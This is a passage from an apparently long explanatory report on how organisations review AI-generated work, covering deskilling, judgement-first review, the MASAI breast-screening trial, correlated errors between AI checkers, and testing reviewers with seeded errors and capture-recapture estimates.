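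Siddique's model of AI-first review gives a rough estimate of how much such a loss of skill would matter. If an engineer who once found 85% of safety issues alone lost the same proportion of that ability as the Polish doctors appeared to lose, the engineer would find 67% alone. If the engineer retained 61% of this reduced ability while reviewing an AI draft, as in Skitka's flight experiment, the reviewed analysis would cover 79% of the issues, compared with 83% without the loss of skill.

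The loss of four points is modest because the AI's own findings make up most of the total. But the company could easily miss it. If it compared its engineers' current work with and without AI, it would see that they find 79% with AI and 67% without, and conclude that AI had added 12 points, even though the same engineers used to find 85% without AI. Budzyń and colleagues raise the same concern about colonoscopy trials, which would exaggerate the benefit of AI if regular use of it has already weakened the skills of the doctors in the comparison group.

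### Why delegation may do little harm

Some skills may no longer be worth keeping. Van de Sande and colleagues compare AI to calculators and autopilots, and argue that losing practice at part of a task becomes unsafe only if institutions don't preserve the skills people need when the tool fails or misleads them. Engineers who review hazard tables still need to be able to think of hazards themselves, but they can forget how to format the table without making the review less safe.

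Doctors can also learn from AI. A tool that marks a growth the doctor overlooked gives immediate feedback, which the doctor might otherwise never receive. *Reply to Henry and East* raises the possibility that its doctors learned from the AI this way, and cites a retrospective study of trainees whose colonoscopies improved after AI-assisted training.

Another reply is that reviewing is practice. A programmer who reads AI-written code all day may get better at reading code, even while getting worse at writing it. This depends on whether people read the code. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), software engineers reported that with AI they used debuggers less and reviewed less of their colleagues' code. One participant in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an interview study, described checking a few functions without reading the rest. Another said, "my coding skills are getting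 rusty because I generate everything from AI."

### What can organisations do about it?

The most common proposal is regular work without AI. Van de Sande and colleagues suggest scheduled periods with the tool switched off, in routine work or in simulation. Another letter in the same exchange recommends similar sessions for trainees. Neither letter reports a trial of the idea.

The Polish study incidentally tested whether regular unaided practice preserves skill, and the result isn't encouraging. After the AI tool arrived, the doctors still performed about 47% of the examinations in the analysis without it. If AI did weaken their searching, doing nearly half of their work unaided was not enough to prevent that. If something else caused the fall, the study provides little evidence on whether such practice works. The doctors in the three-year study also alternated between working with and without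 AI and did not get worse, but nobody compared them with doctors who used AI all the time.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes that systems for assigning work track each junior's progress and reserve for them some tasks slightly beyond their current ability. This would slow the work down, since AI could often finish those tasks sooner. The paper reports no results. Some junior developers have made their own rules. One in *Verification-Conditioned Use* refuses to use any function without understanding the reason for it.

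Changing the tool has better support as a remedy. Balepur and colleagues' chatbot answered questions but left the students to write the code, and they understood the result much better. They also took longer and completed less of the initial task correctly. Many might not choose such a tool, because users in the study preferred agents for their speed and ease even though they reported understanding less. An employer could still require it during training, when learning matters more than output.

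Any rule against using AI also has to be enforced. In an early pilot of Shen and Tamkin's experiment, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. After a stricter warning, about a quarter still did, and the researchers eventually switched to a platform that let them check screen recordings. Those participants were crowd workers with little reason to learn Trio, but an engineer with a deadline may be just as tempted.

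## Which ways of arranging review catch more errors?

The strongest evidence for any arrangement comes from breast screening in Sweden, where AI helped decide which scans a second radiologist should read. Asking reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the AI's has worked in some experiments and not in others. A second AI catches fewer of the first one's errors than its accuracy suggests, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

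Review arrangements differ in what reviewers see, when they see it, and who else checks the work. They also have different drawbacks, which can include added staff time, false alarms, and reviewers rejecting correct AI advice.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

In judgement-first review, the engineer responsible for the elder-care robot would list its hazards before opening the AI's table, so the table could not narrow the engineer's initial search. Any difference between the two lists would then be a reason to look again.

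Much of the research on this idea goes back to *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021). It analysed the answers of 199 people who looked at photographs of meals online and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think first: they answered before seeing the suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or clicked a button to see it. The table shows how often participants picked the right ingredient to replace.

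| | No AI | AI shown at once | Think-first designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The think-first designs recovered a little under half of the accuracy people lost when the AI was wrong. But they hardly changed the overall average, so participants must have done about five points worse on the questions the AI got right. On these rough figures, thinking first raises average accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time. Thinking first could still be worthwhile with a more accurate AI if following a wrong answer does much more harm than ignoring a right one.

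The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that writing down an answer works better than waiting 30 seconds. Participants who trusted the AI more, or wanted to use the system more often, tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, which suggests that organisations should not choose a design by asking users which they like.

Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, tested whether judging before seeing the AI's recommendation helps on its own. Trainee teachers in China read 12 classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. Half of the AI's recommendations contained a deliberate error. For those recommendations, the odds of choosing both the right plan and the right reason were 1.9 times as high among trainees who had judged first. For example, if 40%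 of the other group had answered correctly, 56% of the judgement-first group would have done so. Both groups answered twice, so the benefit did not come from having a second chance.

When the recommendation was correct, the trainees who judged first did slightly worse. The difference could be due to chance, but the 95% confidence interval includes odds of a correct answer up to 40% lower, so judging first may meaningfully reduce accuracy in such cases.

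### Does judging first help professionals?

The results for professionals are less encouraging. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, had 70 American physicians work through written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. One group could use the AI from the start. The other answered first, pasted their answers into the AI, and then revised them. Physicians who started with the AI scored 85% and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that was not significant. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who started with the AI scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points.

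The researchers did not plant errors in the AI's advice, so the trial measured average performance and provides little evidence about how many errors physicians caught. Judging first helps less when the AI is usually right. But the heart-sound trial, in which the AI was often wrong, found no benefit either.

One reason may be that people abandon a correct first answer when they see the AI disagree. In the radiography experiment in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted each image before seeing the AI's feedback. After they saw it, their accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong, with a fall of 9.6 points among students. In an eye-disease study, *Native Intelligence Emerges from Large-Scale Clinical Practice* (2025), trainees changed 75.4% of their preliminary decisions when the AI's top prediction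 differed from theirs, while experts changed 42.6%.

Switching to the AI's answer is useful if people do it mainly when the AI is right. In a pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), participants gave the AI's estimate nearly as much weight as their own independent one. Their answers moved towards the AI's estimate whether or not that estimate was accurate.

Judging first also takes longer. Among physicians who followed the instructions in Everett and colleagues' trial, those who judged first spent about 15% more time on each case. For a hazard analysis, the extra time would be much greater, because the engineer would have to do the whole analysis before opening the AI's table. An organisation that adopted AI to save drafting time would lose most of that saving.

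### Can people reflect after reading the draft instead?

A less demanding option is to prompt people to question the draft after they read it. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this with 214 people who reviewed AI-generated plans and drafts for writing tasks such as summarising a news article. Three of the five tasks contained a planted error. After reading the draft, some participants had to identify an assumption behind a step in the AI's plan. Others had to imagine what would happen if the most important step failed, some did both, and a control group did neither.

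Participants who looked for assumptions accepted flawed drafts least often, and those who imagined a failure accepted them most often. The difference between those two groups was significant, but neither differed significantly from the control group. The paper's summary nevertheless presents the assumptions exercise as the most effective way to reduce over-reliance.

The effect reversed in a further analysis that adjusted for differences between participants and tasks. People who looked for assumptions then had less than half the control group's odds of giving accurate feedback. These inconsistent results give organisations little reason to expect that such prompts will help reviewers catch more errors.

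### Sending only risky cases to a second reader

In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening or to screening with AI. The AI gave each scan a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The AI also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists.

The AI therefore replaced the second reading for most women, but a radiologist still did the first reading of every scan and could find a cancer that the AI had wrongly given a low score. By contrast, when an AI drafts the robot's hazard table, it replaces the first full search, and the engineer who reviews the table may be the only person who can notice a missing hazard.

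The radiologists in MASAI were not fully independent of the AI, because they could see its marks. In the mammography experiment described earlier, readers with AI marks missed more of the cancers that the AI had not marked. Radiologists in the trial may have missed some cancers for the same reason, but the trial measured only the combined effect of the marks and the risk scores.

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the AI arrangement cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%. If workload depended only on the number of readings, about 12% of the scans must have gone to two readers.

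*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reported the final results in January 2026. The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screen and before the next one is due. Radiologists missed some of these cancers at the earlier screen.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
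|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial was designed to test whether the interval cancer rate with AI was no more than 20% higher than with standard screening, and the results showed that it was. The observed rate was 12% lower, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial did not show that AI reduced the rate. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* therefore overstates the result when it reports that AI "reduces" later diagnoses by 12%.

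The improvement in sensitivity is easier to distinguish from chance. Based on the figures in the table, screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, a difference of 76, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers with AI. Some of the other 65 extra cancers might have surfaced after the follow-up ended, and some might never have caused harm.

Even so, this trial is much better evidence than exists for most arrangements. It was randomised, it involved real patients, and the researchers waited two years to see what screening had missed. Radiologists did far less reading, and the results were at least about as good.

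The arrangement may be hard to copy in other fields. A screening programme handles thousands of similar scans and later learns which women had cancer, so it can test whether a low score means low risk. A software company could use a similar arrangement if its records showed that low-scoring changes rarely caused serious defects. A robot company with one hazard analysis and no accident history cannot check a risk score this way.

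### AI as the checker of human work

An AI can also check work that an engineer has finished. If the AI overlooks a hazard the engineer found, the hazard stays in the analysis. Siddique's model gives its best result for this arrangement, but that result depends on invented values.

Everett and colleagues' trial provides some evidence that AI comments help physicians who have already given their own answers. Physicians in the judgement-first group scored 75% with their first answers and 82% after the AI had commented. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, and nearly all the drops were by a single point. The benefit may be smaller than it looks, because the physicians knew that an AI opinion was coming and may have put less effort into their first answers.

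In the trial, the researchers told the AI to analyse each case before considering the physician's answer, but it received both at the same time. Transcripts suggested that its supposedly independent analysis already reflected the physician's. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) describes how a clinician's input can make an AI's recommendations better or worse. It would be safer to give the AI only the case, save its answer, and then compare that answer with the physician's.

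AI can also help during the work. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians listed the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with live AI assistance and 62.3% without it. However, physicians who receive suggestions during a consultation don't form an independent judgement first.

Using AI only as a checker saves no drafting time, and people also have to read the AI's comments and dismiss the wrong ones.

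### Can a second AI check the first?

Having a second AI check the work costs very little compared with a human reviewer. It helps less when the two models often make the same mistakes.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked three models from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) to pick the better response in each of the same 400 pairs. The models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The average correlation between their errors (φ in the double-miss formula) was 0.56.

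That formula roughly estimates how well one such model would check another. The table compares three possible checkers for an AI assumed to be wrong 8% of the time. The last is a small open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. In the experiment, such models were right about 66% of the time, and their errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the leading models.

| Checker | Share of the first AI's errors it catches | Share of correct answers it disputes |
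|---|---|---|
| A model with 92% accuracy and independent errors | 92% | 8% |
| Another leading model | 40% | 4% |
| A small open-weight model | 55% | 33% |

Another leading model catches well under half of the errors, even though it is right 92% of the time. The small model catches more of them because it makes different mistakes, but it also disputes a third of the correct answers. Someone would have to investigate these false alarms, and a busy reviewer might soon start to ignore them.

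Using models from different companies did not help much in this experiment. The errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for three Gemini models from Google.

Adding more models has limited value too. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how one sentence relates to another, for example whether it follows from it or contradicts it. If *k* models have an average error correlation of φ, together they provide about as much information as this number of independent models:

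effective number = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

With nine models and a correlation (φ) of 0.39, the effective number of independent models is about 2.2. Adding more similar models can never raise it above 1/φ, or about 2.6. Even when all nine models agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. The best single model clearly beat the majority vote on two of the three datasets and performed about as well on the third.

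Better models may still make the same errors as each other. Kim, Garg and colleagues examined more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one multiple-choice test, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found correlated errors between LLMs and a different kind of AI judge.

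These studies may overstate how often models make the same errors. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) points out that models sometimes agree on a "wrong" answer because the test is flawed. In Kohli's experiment, an error meant disagreeing with the majority of 100 people about a sentence, which is partly a matter of interpretation. None of these tests involved finding hazards or checking engineering calculations, so errors in those tasks could be more or less correlated.

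Some researchers try to correct for shared errors. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) gave less weight to models that depended on each other and got better results than with a simple majority vote. But the established ways of combining votes that Kohli tried closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy independent models would have achieved.

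Giving the checker different evidence is a more promising approach. *JuryProbe* (2026) proposes identifying approved claims on which AI judges are likely to share an error, then checking those claims against sources. For the elder-care robot, a second AI could compare the hazard table with accident reports that the first AI never saw, and ordinary software could recalculate the arm's stopping distance. These checks would not depend entirely on what the two models learned in training.

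### More people and personal accountability

A second reviewer helps most when they start from the original evidence. In breast screening, for example, blinded second readers found cancers that first readers had missed, but also raised more false alarms.

A second person adds much less when both people rely on the same aid. In Skitka and Mosier's flight simulator study, the average crew missed about 31% of the events that the aid failed to announce. Pairs did no better than individuals, although two people who each missed 31% independently would together have missed fewer than 10%.

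In the experiments that Stein cites, feeling personally responsible reduced people's errors more than a required procedure did. A company could therefore tell the robotics engineer that they will later have to explain to colleagues any hazards the analysis missed, instead of only checking that they completed the review form.

Accountability is easy to introduce, but reviewers also need enough time and authority. An engineer who has one hour to check 200 rows will miss hazards however responsible they feel. Accountability could also make reviewers too cautious, so that they reject correct AI output to protect themselves. Skitka and Mosier's experiments used a flight simulator, and accountability could have a weaker effect after years of routine document review.

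Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the person who approves an AI's work should not benefit from its approval. For example, a manager who has promised a release date would be a poor choice to sign a robot's hazard analysis. They also suggest that employers drop productivity targets that discourage scrutiny.

### Links, warnings and limits on volume

Designers can make errors easier to notice by linking each claim to its source. But the source may not apply to the case at hand, as the Idaho tool's mistake about reactor fuel showed, and links don't help reviewers notice a hazard that the draft omits. The Idaho team did not measure whether the citations helped reviewers catch more errors.

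Marking uncertain output has better evidence behind it, from the trial in which accuracy ratings and traffic-light colours raised physicians' scores.

Hiding unreliable output may be riskier than marking it. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested an AI that withheld predictions likely to be wrong from clinicians who were assessing patients with acute respiratory failure. Withholding them reduced the harm from automation bias overall, but clinicians missed more problems that were present. They may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. Displaying "not assessed" might prevent this, but that would need to be tested.

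Mitchell and colleagues propose many other aids for people who supervise AI agents:

- The agent stops before a consequential action until a person has verified it, and may offer several options instead of one.
- The agent finishes a logical unit of work and presents all the changes together, so the reviewer can see how they relate.
- Software checks anything that does not require judgement, which leaves people more time for what does.
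- Reviewers take compulsory breaks, share long tasks in shifts, and rotate between work with and without AI.
- The interface asks questions at critical moments, such as what assumption an approval rests on.

The paper argues for these measures from earlier research but does not test them together. Some have weak support. The question about assumptions, for example, closely resembles the exercise that Ghosh and colleagues tested without finding a clear benefit. Grouping changes could also produce batches too large to read carefully. Breaks and shifts have the advantage of not relying on reviewers to notice when they are tired.

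A limit on volume would address the problem at the software company He and colleagues studied, where each reviewer faced about twice as many changes as before. If a careful review takes an hour and reviewers have 20 hours a week for reviewing, the company could set a cap of 20 changes a week per reviewer. Authors would have to wait, make fewer changes, or help to review. The company would lose some of the speed it hoped to gain by buying AI tools, so managers would probably be tempted to raise the cap before a deadline.

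### Should people stop reviewing where AI is better?

If an AI is right more often than its reviewer, routine review can lower accuracy. Suppose the AI is wrong in a share *e* of cases. The reviewer corrects a share *c* of its errors but changes a share *s* of its correct answers to wrong ones. Review improves accuracy only if:

*ec* > (1 − *e*)*s*

If an AI is wrong 5% of the time and a reviewer corrects half of its errors, review reduces the total number of errors only if the reviewer changes fewer than 2.6% of the correct answers to wrong ones. If the AI is wrong only 1% of the time, the limit falls to about 0.5%, or one correct answer in 200, which even a careful reviewer could reach.

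Some medical evidence supports this argument. In the eye-disease study, when participants kept their first decision, 19.5% of those decisions were errors that the AI could have corrected, and only 3.5% were correct decisions kept despite a wrong AI suggestion. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a trial in which physicians with GPT-4 managed patients' care better than physicians without it, but took longer and did not automatically outperform GPT-4 alone.

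In Everett and colleagues' trial, the AI also scored higher alone than either group of physicians who used it. They report its score as 90% in their summary and 87% in their results, compared with 85% and 82% for the two groups of physicians. The physicians did not measurably improve on the AI's answers, but the differences were not statistically significant, so the trial does not show that removing the physicians would have improved the diagnoses.

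People freed from routine review could do more useful work. AJMC, a healthcare publication, quotes Gommers as saying that the MASAI results potentially justify using AI to relieve radiologists so that they can focus on other clinical tasks. This might shorten patients' waiting times. When an expert spends time on checks that add nothing, another patient waits longer for that expert.

The case for dropping routine review is strong only under several conditions:

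- The AI has outperformed the actual reviewers on the kinds of cases it will handle, and the reviewers had all the information they would have at work.
- Reviewers cannot tell which outputs they should override. If they can recognise a type of case that the AI handles badly, the organisation can send them those cases and leave out the rest.
- The organisation learns the true outcomes soon enough to notice if the AI gets worse. Individual reviewers may not notice, as the heart-sound trial showed.
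- One wrong answer cannot cause a disaster before someone has a chance to correct it.
- The reassigned staff prevent more harm in their new work than they did as reviewers.

The formula also counts every error equally. But if the robot engineer adds a false hazard to a good analysis, the company wastes a few hours investigating it, whereas finding a missing hazard may save a life. Review could therefore reduce the share of correct entries in the table and still make the robot safer.

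Breast screening comes close to meeting these conditions, but even in the MASAI trial a radiologist read every scan, so the trial did not test AI alone. Hazard analysis is much further from meeting them, because without a complete list of hazards nobody can prove that the AI is better than the engineer.

The table compares the arrangements by the evidence for them and what they cost.

| Arrangement | Evidence | Main cost |
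|---|---|---|
| Judge before seeing the AI's answer | Helped when the AI was wrong in Yan's experiment; no clear benefit for physicians in Everett and colleagues' trial or in the heart-sound trial | The reviewer does the task in full and may reject some correct advice |
| Answer prompts after reading the draft | No significant gain over no prompt for Ghosh and colleagues | A little extra time |
| Send only risky cases to two readers | No worse for interval cancers, according to Gommers and colleagues; 44% less reading, according to Lund University | A tested risk score and years of follow-up |
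| AI checks finished human work | Physicians' scores rose from 75% to 82% in Everett and colleagues' trial | All the original human work, plus time to assess the AI's comments |
| A second AI checks the first | Leading models shared errors 7.7 times as often as independence predicts, according to Hossain and colleagues | Cheap to run, but agreement can give false reassurance |
| A second person | Found more cancers when blinded to the first verdict; no measurable gain in Skitka and Mosier's crews with a shared aid | Up to twice the staff time, and more false alarms |
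| Personal accountability | Fewer errors in the experiments that Stein cites | Reviewers need enough time and authority, and may become too cautious |
| Marks for uncertain output | Physicians scored 7.6 points higher with accuracy ratings and colours | People may trust unmarked errors more |
| Breaks, shifts and limits on volume | Proposals from research on attention and fatigue, such as those of Mitchell and colleagues | Slower output |
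| No routine human review | AI alone scored about as well as physicians with AI in Everett and colleagues' trial | Continuous tracking of outcomes, and no person to catch a rare but serious error |

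## How can an organisation tell whether its reviewers still catch errors?

An organisation can test whether its reviewers still catch errors by giving them work that contains errors it knows about, or by having someone else check a sample of the work they approved. Routine records, such as how often reviewers change the AI's output, can look the same whether reviewers catch every error or almost none.

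### Why routine records are weak evidence

Suppose reviewers check 1,000 AI outputs and change 20 of them, an override rate of 2%. Each row of the table describes a situation that would produce this rate.

| Errors made by the AI | Errors corrected | Correct outputs made wrong | Errors left after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| 50 | 0 | 20 | 70 |

A falling override rate is just as ambiguous. Stein suggests treating it as a possible early sign that reviewers have come to rely too heavily on the AI, but the rate would also fall if the AI made fewer errors.

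Other records have similar gaps. A signature means someone accepted responsibility for the work, but they may not have read it closely. If an engineer approved 200 rows of a hazard table in four minutes, the review was almost certainly poor, but if the engineer had spent eight hours, that would not prove it was good. Users may be satisfied with a tool because it saves them the effort of checking. In software, the share of changes that developers later reverse can stay flat while reviewers miss more defects.

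### How airports test baggage screeners

An organisation can place known errors, called seeded errors, in the work to test whether reviewers find them. The best-established example is threat image projection, which airports use to test the screeners who search X-ray images of baggage. Schwaninger and Wales note in *One year later* that the basic idea predates airport screening, citing a 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspection. The US Federal Aviation Administration was preparing to test it on baggage screeners by 1995, when it published Fobes and McAnulty's *Test and Evaluation Plan for Screener Proficiency Evaluation and Reporting System (SPEARS)*.

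*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, describes how the system works. While screeners examine real bags, the software adds a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife at a random position, usually in 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the item was fake. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without it; otherwise, staff inspect the bag further.

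The system records each fake item as a hit or a miss. When a screener misses a fake item, a message appears, as Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) explain in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*. The European Union requires extra training for screeners whose hit rate is too low.

The fake items may also improve the performance they measure. Real bombs are extremely rare in baggage, and people tend to miss rare targets, so airports use the fakes to make threats more common and give screeners regular feedback. The hit rate comes from screeners who know a test could appear at any moment, and they might do worse if the airport stopped testing them.

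Buser and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million fake items shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to take real prohibited items through security in their baggage. Screeners found the item in 79% of those tests. Screeners whose hit rate on fake items was one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test.

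Fake items therefore helped distinguish better screeners from worse ones. But screeners found a larger share of the fake items than of the real ones, so an airport should not assume that someone who scores 90% on fake items would find 90% of real threats.

Hit rates can also mislead because a screener who raised an alarm on every bag would score 100%. The 333 screeners in Hofer and Schwaninger's study each raised alarms on between 0% and 19% of bags without a fake item. Some systems for checked baggage also insert images of harmless bags, which lets airports measure false alarms properly. An organisation that seeds errors in AI-generated work could also count how often reviewers change correct entries.

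### How many seeded errors does a test need?

Suppose reviewers catch all 30 errors in a test. If their true miss rate is *q*, the probability of this result is (1 − *q*)³⁰, which falls to 5% when *q* is about 9.5%. The organisation can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the miss rate is below about 10%. For *n* seeded errors, all of them caught, the upper limit is:

*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

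| Seeded errors, all caught | Highest plausible miss rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

Reviewers would have to catch about 300 seeded errors in a row to show that their miss rate is below 1%. At one seeded error a week, testing one reviewer would take almost six years. Ten reviewers receiving one each week could complete the test in about seven months, but the result would be a group average, which could hide one weak reviewer.

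An organisation would also need about 200 seeded errors before a decline and another 200 after it to have an 80% chance of noticing that the detection rate had fallen from 90% to 80%. Stein recommends periodic blind tests of this kind for nuclear reviewers and sees a falling detection rate as a possible early warning. A hospital that reads thousands of scans could collect enough results, but a regulator that reviews a few long applications a year would struggle to.

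Comparing individual screeners is difficult even at an airport. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 fake items per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. They recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the person, such as compulsory retraining, and reaching that took an average of 214 items. As hit rates rose, screeners' scores became harder to tell apart. In the last six months of the study, a reliability of 0.8 would have taken 324 items, more than over 80% of the screeners had seen. The researchers advise replacing the easiest images when the average hit rate approaches 90%.

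Even a small test can reveal a bad review. If the engineer who checks the elder-care robot's hazard table misses six of ten seeded errors, the company can be 95% confident that the miss rate for such errors is above 30%. Catching all ten would be much weaker evidence of a good review, since the miss rate could still be as high as 26%.

### Do seeded errors resemble real ones?

All these calculations assume that seeded errors are about as hard to find as real ones. Airport screeners have said they sometimes recognise a fake item because it looks artificial. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger tested 83 screeners on 600 fake-threat images from a European airport. About one image in six had a visible flaw, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or lay at an odd angle to everything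 else in the tray.

Fake items that seemed to pass through other objects had no clear effect on detection, but odd angles made the items easier to find. Without these alignment flaws, the airport's miss rate on fake items would have been an estimated 12.8% instead of 11.7%, so the unrealistic images made screeners look only slightly better than they were.

The problem may be worse in software. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) traces the use of seeded defects to a 1972 proposal by Harlan Mills of IBM. Suppose testers find 16 of 20 seeded defects, or 80%, and 40 real ones. If they found the same share of the real defects, there were 50 and ten remain. But the software reliability researcher John Musa and his co-authors argued that seeded defects are much easier to find. If the testers found only half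 of the real defects, 40 remain rather than ten.

To test reviewers of AI-generated work, an organisation could reuse mistakes that the AI made in earlier drafts. But if it used only mistakes that reviewers had caught, the test would be too easy. It should also include mistakes that were found after approval, and change the whole set regularly so that reviewers don't learn to recognise them.

The test should include omissions as well as wrong entries. The company could delete a correct row from the robot's table, such as the one about a resident who asks for a second dose of medicine, to see whether the engineer searches for missing hazards.

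### Keeping seeded errors out of finished work

A seeded error can cause harm if nobody removes it. In January 2010, Slovak police hid plastic explosives in an airline passenger's luggage to test sniffer dogs. The Irish Times' *Slovakian comedy of errors* reports that a dog found them, but its handler removed only one of two batches before being called to another job. The passenger unknowingly flew to Dublin with the other, and Irish police arrested him three days later. The explosives could not have gone off without a detonator.

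People can also mistake a test for a real threat. The Los Angeles Times' *LAX Terminals Cleared; Security Test Blamed* reports that a screener mistook a projected image of a gun for a real one, so officials cleared parts of two terminals and 15 flights were delayed. *Software Failure Causes Airport Evacuation* (Schneier, 2006) describes a case at Atlanta's airport in 2006, when the software failed to display its usual message, "This is a test". Officials closed the security checkpoints for two hours, disrupting at least 120 flights, according to AviationPros' *Glitch Caused Atlanta Airport Shutdown*.

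An organisation that plants errors in safety documents to test its reviewers needs someone other than the reviewer to keep a list of every planted error. Before anyone uses a document, software can compare it with the list and block its release if a planted error remains. Deliberate omissions need to be listed and checked too, because a deleted hazard is harder to notice than a wrong number.

Seeding a separate copy is safer because the finished document never contains the false entries. But reviewers who realise they are reading a test copy may check it more carefully than usual. The company also has to make sure nobody uses figures from the copy elsewhere.

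### Estimating how many errors two reviewers missed

An organisation can make an estimate without seeding errors by having two reviewers work separately and measuring the overlap between their lists, as in the earlier example of two teams listing a chemical plant's hazards. Biologists use the same method to count animals. They catch and mark some, release them, and see how many marked animals turn up in the next catch.

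Suppose two engineers check a document and find 20 and 15 errors, with 12 in common. The estimated total is the product of the two counts divided by the number in common:

20 × 15 / 12 = 25

Together, the engineers found 23 different errors (20 + 15 − 12), so about two remain.

El Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, explain that this formula assumes the reviewers are independent and all errors are equally easy to find. For two reviewers, they recommend a version that corrects for small numbers by adding one to each count and subtracting one at the end:

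(21 × 16 / 13) − 1 ≈ 24.8

This version also gives an answer when the reviewers found no errors in common, where the simpler formula would divide by zero. In El Emam and Laitenberger's simulations, the estimated totals were often far off, but using the corrected formula to decide whether to reinspect a document generally worked better than never reinspecting.

Briand and colleagues tested estimates of this kind on inspections by software professionals at NASA, using documents with known defects. The estimates were usually too low, and none of the methods was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. With four or five, the best methods had a median error of 5% to 16%. One reason for low estimates is that some defects are easier for everyone to find than others.

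An AI draft can make the estimate much worse. Suppose the document again contains 25 errors, but both engineers start from an AI's list of 12 of them and accept all 12. Of the other 13 errors, one engineer finds four and the other finds three, with one in common. They now have 16 and 15 errors, with 13 in common:

16 × 15 / 13 ≈ 18.5

The engineers have found 18 different errors, so the formula suggests that less than one remains. In fact, seven remain.

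Leaving the AI's 12 errors out of the calculation improves the estimate. For the errors the engineers found themselves, the formula gives 4 × 3 / 1 = 12, close to the true 13. But this result depends on a single error that both engineers found, and a second shared error would have cut it to six. The estimate would also be too low if the AI's list had led both engineers to look in the same places.

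### Checking a sample of approved work

An organisation can choose approved work at random and ask another expert to repeat the task from the original evidence, without first seeing the AI's output or the reviewer's decision.

This could show which row of the override table is closest to the truth. Suppose the expert redoes the work behind 100 of the 980 outputs that reviewers left unchanged and finds that eight were wrong. This suggests about 78 errors among the 980. If all 20 changes were genuine corrections, the AI made about 98 errors and reviewers caught 20% of them. The sample is small, so the detection rate could plausibly be from 12% to 37%. The rate would be lower if the expert also missed some errors.

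The same sample gives an estimate of the AI's error rate, here about 10%, which the organisation can track over time. Schlicker and colleagues suggest also monitoring changes in how common a condition is and in the mix of patients. A tool can become less accurate when the cases change, even if nobody has changed the model.

An organisation could detect changes in the model by running the AI on a fixed set of cases with known answers after every update. This would not show how well the AI handles new kinds of case, so the organisation also needs fresh samples from current work.

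### Comparing reviewed work with the alternatives

An organisation cannot judge whether its review arrangement works from a detection rate alone. Schlicker and colleagues propose that oversight could count as successful if the reviewed work is better than the AI's alone, or if it is no worse than people's unaided work. In their heart-sound trial, doctors did worse than the AI when it was most accurate, and worse than the unaided baseline once the AI had become unreliable.

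Suppose an AI makes errors in 10% of cases and reviewers correct a fifth of those errors without adding any. The final error rate is 8%, which is lower than the AI's alone. But if the same people would make errors in only 5% of cases without AI, introducing it has made the work worse.

Comparing the accuracy of the AI's work before and after review would reveal the opposite problem, in which reviewers of a very accurate AI introduce more errors than they correct.

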